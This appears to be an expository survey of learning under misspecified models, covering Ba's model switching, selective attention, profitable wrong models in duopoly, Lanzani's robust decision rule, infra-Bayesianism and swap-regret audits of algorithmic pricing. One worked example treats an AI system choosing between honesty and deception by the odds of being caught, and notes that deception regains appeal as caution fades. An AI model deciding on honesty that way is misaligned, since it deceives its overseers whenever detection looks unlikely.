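Sometimes a new model ends an error even though its users do worse, because everyone can see the results of what those users try. Doctors who noticed a similarity between morning sickness and insomnia prescribed thalidomide for morning sickness, with terrible effects on unborn children. The data also showed that the drug stops blood vessels from growing, which led to its successful use against myeloma, a cancer. Doctors could use that finding without adopting the new view of morning sickness.

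#### Switching to a model that fits better

*Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) considers a single person who has a rival model in mind from the start. The person acts on one model at a time and switches when the data are more likely under the other by some factor, such as 20. Each model's likelihood is an average over its possible parameter values, weighted by the person's initial belief in them.

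A person can then keep a wrong model forever with positive probability, even with unlimited data and the true model as the alternative. Suppose the wrong model puts 10% of its initial weight on a parameter value that correctly predicts everything the person will see while acting on that value. The wrong model then gives any record of those observations at least a tenth of the probability that the true model gives it. The true model can never look more than ten times as likely, so a person who needs a likelihood ratio of 20 to switch never will.

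Ba's exact result requires that the wrong model lead to a stable self-confirming equilibrium and that the initial weight on the matching parameter values exceed one divided by the threshold (5% here). A simple wrong model can meet the second condition more easily than a complicated correct one. If a correct model spreads its weight evenly over 1,000 possibilities and only one matches the data, that one has a weight of 0.1%. A lower threshold makes it easier to leave a wrong model, but also to abandon a correct one after an unlucky run of data.

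Ba applies this to workers' confidence in their own ability. An overconfident worker can settle on an effort level at which output matches the forecast, so overconfidence persists whatever alternative model the worker considers. An underconfident worker with a limited choice of effort levels has no such level for a range of underestimates, and so keeps seeing evidence against the model.

#### Attending only to what seems relevant

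Both theories assume that people use all the data they have. Fudenberg and Lanzani report that Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein drop this assumption and suppose that people notice only the events that their current model treats as relevant to their payoff. A person whose model is wrong about how often such an event occurs may switch to a model that includes the truth, but errors about anything else can last.

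Suppose a shopkeeper decides each morning how many umbrellas to put out and believes that rain depends only on the season. The shopkeeper accurately tracks how often it rains in each season. But a barometer seems irrelevant under this belief, so the shopkeeper never compares its readings with the weather and never learns that they forecast rain. The theory applies when the learner's actions do not affect the data, just as putting out umbrellas does not affect the rain, so it does not directly cover sellers whose prices determine the data they see.

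#### Wrong models that pay

Comparing profits can also keep a wrong model in use. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2025) studies two firms that choose how much to produce. Suppose each unit earns 12 minus the two firms' total output. If both firms understand this, each produces 4 units and earns 16.

Now one firm wrongly believes that an extra unit lowers the price by half as much as it really does. It learns the rest of its demand curve from the prices it sees. It settles at an output of 6, and its rival's best reply is 3. The firm earns 18 and the rival earns 9. The firm expects to earn 3 per unit and does, so it sees no reason to change in either its forecasts or its profits. A firm that believed its rival's output had no effect on the price could also end up producing 6.

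The mistaken firm gains only if rivals recognise it and respond to it. If they could not recognise it, a firm with the correct model would do at least as well. The mistaken firm also has to be rare. If both firms made the same mistake, each would produce 4.8 and earn about 11.5. An earlier version of the paper, *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (2022), adds that without strategic interaction, a correct model does at least as well in the long run, unless the data cannot distinguish between several of its descriptions.

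### Decisions that allow for a wrong model

A learner that suspects its model is wrong but has no better one must still act, and it could use the model's best-fitting values. In *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) examine when a Bayesian decision-maker should do so, given that these values often differ from the quantities that matter. They find initial beliefs that lead the decision-maker to the best-fitting value, but small changes in those beliefs can prevent this.

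Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, proposes a more cautious rule. For each model q in its class, the learner imagines an opponent who may replace q with any other distribution p but pays a penalty for moving far from it. An action's value under q is

min over p of { E_p[payoff] + D(p, q)/λ },

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of q when the data come from p. The learner averages these values over its beliefs about q. The number λ measures its concern that the model is wrong. As λ approaches zero, the penalty becomes prohibitive and the rule reduces to ordinary expected payoff.

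The system gets 10 for honesty, 100 for a successful deception and −100 if someone catches it deceiving. Its model puts the risk of getting caught at no more than 10%, although the true risk is 80%. At a 10% risk, deception has an expected payoff of 80. With λ = 0.01, the value of deception falls to about 51. With λ = 0.02, it falls to about 7.5, which is less than the 10 for honesty, so the system chooses honesty. At that point the imagined opponent has raised the risk of getting caught to 86%. The system avoids a loss even though its model still excludes the true risk.

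In Lanzani's theory, λ rises when the models explain the past badly and falls when they explain it well. A learner that judges its models too leniently ends up in a Berk-Nash equilibrium, if it settles at all. One that judges them too harshly ends up preparing for the worst case. A learner that uses a proper likelihood test falls between these two, and can guarantee itself the best safe payoff when its models are wrong while still having no long-run regret when they are right.

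This learner may never settle. While the system is honest, nothing contradicts its model, so its concern can fade until deception looks attractive again. Failures then bring the concern back. Lanzani uses the same kind of cycle to explain why central banks have alternated between cautious and aggressive policies. The theory also fits evidence that about 40% of taxpayers think of a complicated tax schedule as a flat rate, but fewer act on that belief.

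Caution lowers the learner's average payoff when the model is right. If a harmless gamble had the same payoffs and the 10% risk were accurate, a learner with λ = 0.02 would give up an average of 70 each time it declined. The rule also protects little against an error that fits the data. Two sellers at the joint-monopoly price find that their forecasts are correct, so their concern would fade and they would keep their prices.

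Infra-Bayesianism, which the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel from 2020, defines a hypothesis as a set of probability distributions instead of a single distribution over everything the learner might observe. The learner chooses the plan with the best worst-case expected payoff over the set. Because the set can specify some features of the world and leave others open, a hypothesis can be true even if the learner could never describe the world in full. The learner can still give up hypotheses whose definite predictions fail.

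Suppose a seller in the example market knows how its sales depend on both prices but not how its rival sets its price. Its hypothesis is only that the rival's price will be between 0.5 and 1. The worst case is 0.5, and the best price against it is 0.625, which guarantees a revenue of about 0.39. The guarantee holds for any pattern of rival prices within that range.

If the rival charges 1, the seller earns 0.547 instead of the 0.5625 it could have earned, a loss of about 3%. If its hypothesis had allowed any rival price from 0 to 1, it would have charged 0.5 and lost 11%. A wider set is more likely to contain the truth but leads to more cautious decisions. The guarantee fails if the truth lies outside every set the learner considers, and working out the worst case over a large set of possible worlds can take a lot of computation.

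### Audits of past prices

An outsider does not have to share the seller's model. Hartline describes an audit, developed with co-authors, that asks only whether a seller could have earned more against the prices its rivals actually charged. If u_i(a) is what the seller would have earned in period i at price a, and a_i is the price it did charge, its regret per period is

(1/n) × [ max over a of Σ u_i(a) − Σ u_i(a_i) ].

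This measure compares the seller's earnings with what the best single price would have earned. The audit uses a stricter measure, *swap regret*, which checks, for each price the seller used, whether a different price would have earned more in those periods. Suppose a rival alternates between 1 and 0.5, and the seller in the example market charges 0.625 against the high price and 0.75 against the low one. The seller would have earned about 0.012 more per period with the best single price, and about 0.016 more by exchanging its two prices. The seller's changing prices show that it could distinguish the two situations, and swap regret measures how well it used that information.

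Hartline calls a seller's behaviour competitive if its swap regret goes to zero. Any seller can achieve this with standard algorithms, whatever its rivals do. An auditor can check for it without source code or evidence of intent.

Prices that are high by mistake should fail the audit. If two oblivious sellers both charge 1, each has a regret of 0.0625 per period, because it could have earned that much more by cutting its own price. The audit does not use the fitted line that makes such a cut look like a loss. Q-learning sellers that punish price cuts should fail too, because the audit compares prices within a period and ignores the threat of later punishment. The audit can therefore detect both mistakes and learned collusion without distinguishing between them.

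The test also separates the two sellers in Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' example. The seller whose algorithm learns to charge just under 1 passes, because that price is a good reply to its rival. The other seller, which randomises between 1 and 0.5 to keep prices high, fails because it could earn far more by always slightly undercutting its rival.

#### The data an audit needs

The auditor must know what the seller would have earned at prices it did not charge. If the seller has charged only 1 for a year, its records cannot show what 0.75 would have earned. The basic version of the audit therefore requires the seller to try every price with some minimum probability and to record the probabilities it used.

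Hartline gives a bound on how much data is enough. Suppose there are k possible prices, the highest is P, and the seller tries each with probability at least α. To pass sellers with regret up to R and fail those above 2R, with a chance of error of at most δ, the number of periods needed grows no faster than

(kP/(αR))² × log(k/δ).

Halving either the target regret or the rate of testing multiplies this by four. With ten prices up to 1, each tested with probability 1%, a target of 0.03 and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives about six billion, ignoring a constant factor. This is an upper bound, so real audits might need much less, and later work relaxes some of the assumptions. Still, the bound is of little use to a shop that changes its prices once a day.

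The testing requirement could lower prices by itself, because constant independent tests move oblivious sellers towards the Nash price.

#### When the auditor does not know the seller's costs

Regret depends on profit, and outsiders rarely know a seller's costs. The audit therefore uses whichever cost makes the seller's regret smallest, which can let a mistaken seller pass. Hartline reports a simulation in which Q-learning sellers settled on high prices that looked competitive for sellers with higher costs.

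In the example market, a seller with no costs charges 1 against a rival that also charges 1. If the seller had a cost of 0.5 per unit, 1 would be the right price, so an auditor who knows only prices and sales will infer a cost of 0.5 and a regret of zero. The Boston rent simulation had the same difficulty in reverse, since the researchers chose each landlord's unobserved cost by assuming that its rent was competitive.

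It helps if the auditor can establish a limit on the cost. If the cost is at most 0.2, the smallest regret that fits the seller's behaviour is 0.0225. Price changes also help, because a single cost has to explain every price. Suppose both sellers charge 0.8 half the time and 1 the rest. The first price implies a cost of 0.2 and the second a cost of 0.5. The single cost that best fits both prices is 0.35, which leaves a regret of about 0.006 per period. This is above zero, but an auditor with a target of 0.03 would still pass the seller.

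The audit can also fail a seller that has made no mistake, because it treats each period separately. A shop that charges little this month to win customers who will return at full price would appear to be losing money for no reason.
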